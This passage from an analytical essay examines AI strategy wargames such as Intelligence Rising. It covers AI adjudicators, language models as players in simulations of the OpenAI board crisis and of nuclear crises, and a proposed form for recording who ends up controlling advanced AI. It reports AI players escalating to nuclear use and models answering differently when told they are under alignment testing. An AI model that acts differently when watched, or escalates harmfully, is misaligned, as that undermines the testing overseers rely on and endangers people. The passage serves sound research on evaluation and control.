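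These changes had little effect on the overall success rate. A panel of four AI adjudicators reversed 40 outcomes, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Much of the variation was inconsistency, since an AI that set the difficulty itself changed 14 to 16 per cent of its outcomes when Epstein ran it again.

Some of the exercise's conclusions held up better than others. The conclusion that a condition on releasing future AI agents would be adopted depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first run. The conclusion that the next generation of agents would continue its predecessors' work depended on only 15 rulings, and it held in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel.

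In Intelligence Rising, a single ruling on nationalisation or a single safety roll can decide who ends up in control, so a count of final winners is probably fragile. Epstein didn't test human facilitators, who might be more consistent or less, and the experiment can't show which rulings were right.

### Language models as players

AI players could play far more games than human volunteers. In *Wargames*, Johnson, Saatchi, Maas and colleagues (2024) used them to simulate the struggle for control of OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. Altman returned in only 4 of the 20 simulations, and the researchers conclude that his return was unlikely.

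With only twenty runs, the rate in this simulation could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent, even if the runs were independent. The real Altman did return. That is only one event, but it favours a simulation that gave him an 80 per cent chance over one that gave him 20 per cent by a factor of four.

The set-up also shaped the results. The designers told each AI player to aim for control of OpenAI or the best possible position, and an AI adjudicator had to name a winner. In one run, it chose Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, for trying to recruit OpenAI's staff. So a "winner" didn't necessarily control OpenAI, and the adjudicator couldn't conclude that several people shared power. Johnson and colleagues add that the AI players had a poor sense of time and that invented facts built up in longer simulations.

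Wargames about nuclear crises have differed widely in how often one side prevails, which a study of control would need to measure. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI models play 21 crises against one another. In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and every game had a winner. By contrast, RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI simulations in which decisive victories were rare and most games ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

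In Payne's games, the winner also depended on whether there was a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, these results are a reason to interpret the last-round gambles in Intelligence Rising with care, because real-world time sets a deadline there.

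Researchers disagree about why AI players escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the cause is the goals that designers give the players. Their game differed from Payne's both in those goals and in letting players describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

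Small changes in wording can have large effects. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence, which told the models that this was a test of alignment with human values, cut the average from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the sentence, but for only eight with it. An AI playing a company chief might likewise become more cautious about deploying RTAI if its briefing mentioned a study of AI safety.

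AI players can also be unrealistic in ways that are hard to notice. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. Experts found its moves coherent but too measured for the Kremlin, partly because its instructions penalised escalation. By contrast, in an earlier study that Payne cites, AI players were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts.

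Running more games won't fix these biases. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews research suggesting that AI players can resemble people on average but become more predictable as they become more capable. If a model makes nearly the same choice every time, repeating the game adds almost no new information.

AI players are more useful for comparing rules. In the 320 games of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models differed greatly in how often they went to war, but adding more powers to the game made war more common for all of them, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Researchers could similarly test whether requiring approval from Congress, or adding a third company, makes it less likely that one team ends up in control. If the effect appeared across several models, they could check it in a smaller number of games with people. Payne also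 thinks AI wargames need to be calibrated against human behaviour in this way.

### A form that would make outcomes countable

A short standard form would make the existing kinds of games much more informative. Outsiders could already classify how the 17 Intelligence Rising games with reports ended, but facilitators may have been more likely to write up memorable games. If 5 of the 17 had ended with one team in control, the share among all 43 could be from 12 to 72 per cent, depending on the other 26. Organisers would therefore have to fill in the form for every game, including dull or unfinished ones.

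Epstein proposes that anyone who uses AI to judge results should publish a statement of how the AI made its rulings and how many rulings each conclusion depends on. A version for AI strategy games could add questions about control. The last column of the table shows this version filled in for the online game of Intelligence Rising that ended with China dominating the world.

| Item | What to record | Example |
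|---|---|---|
| Version | Rules, starting position and seats | Online version; United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent |
| People | Number and experience of players; whether the facilitator designed the game | Five players; China's had played before |
| Ending | Victory, disaster or time limit | China safely developed Comprehensive AI Services |
| Control between countries | Who decides how to use the most advanced AI, and who could still stop them | China; nobody |
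| Control between state and company | Full takeover, partnership or independence, and who decides on deployment | Chinese government decided; Tencent's authority unclear |
| Control inside the leading team | One person, a small group or a wider body | Unclear, because one player ran the whole government |
| Decisive rulings | The odds, the result and the facilitator's reasons | Congress didn't approve submission to China; Alphabet's AGI attempt failed; China's system was safe |
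| Counter-moves | Who tried what, and whether it worked | Arms-control-style treaty on AI, AGI attempt and nuclear attack; none stopped China |

Organisers should settle the definitions before the first game, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a partnership was really a takeover. A second person who knows the rules but didn't run the game should classify the ending separately, and the organisers should publish how often the two classifications differed. Players could say who was still able to stop the leader, since a team may have had a move left that the facilitator never considered.
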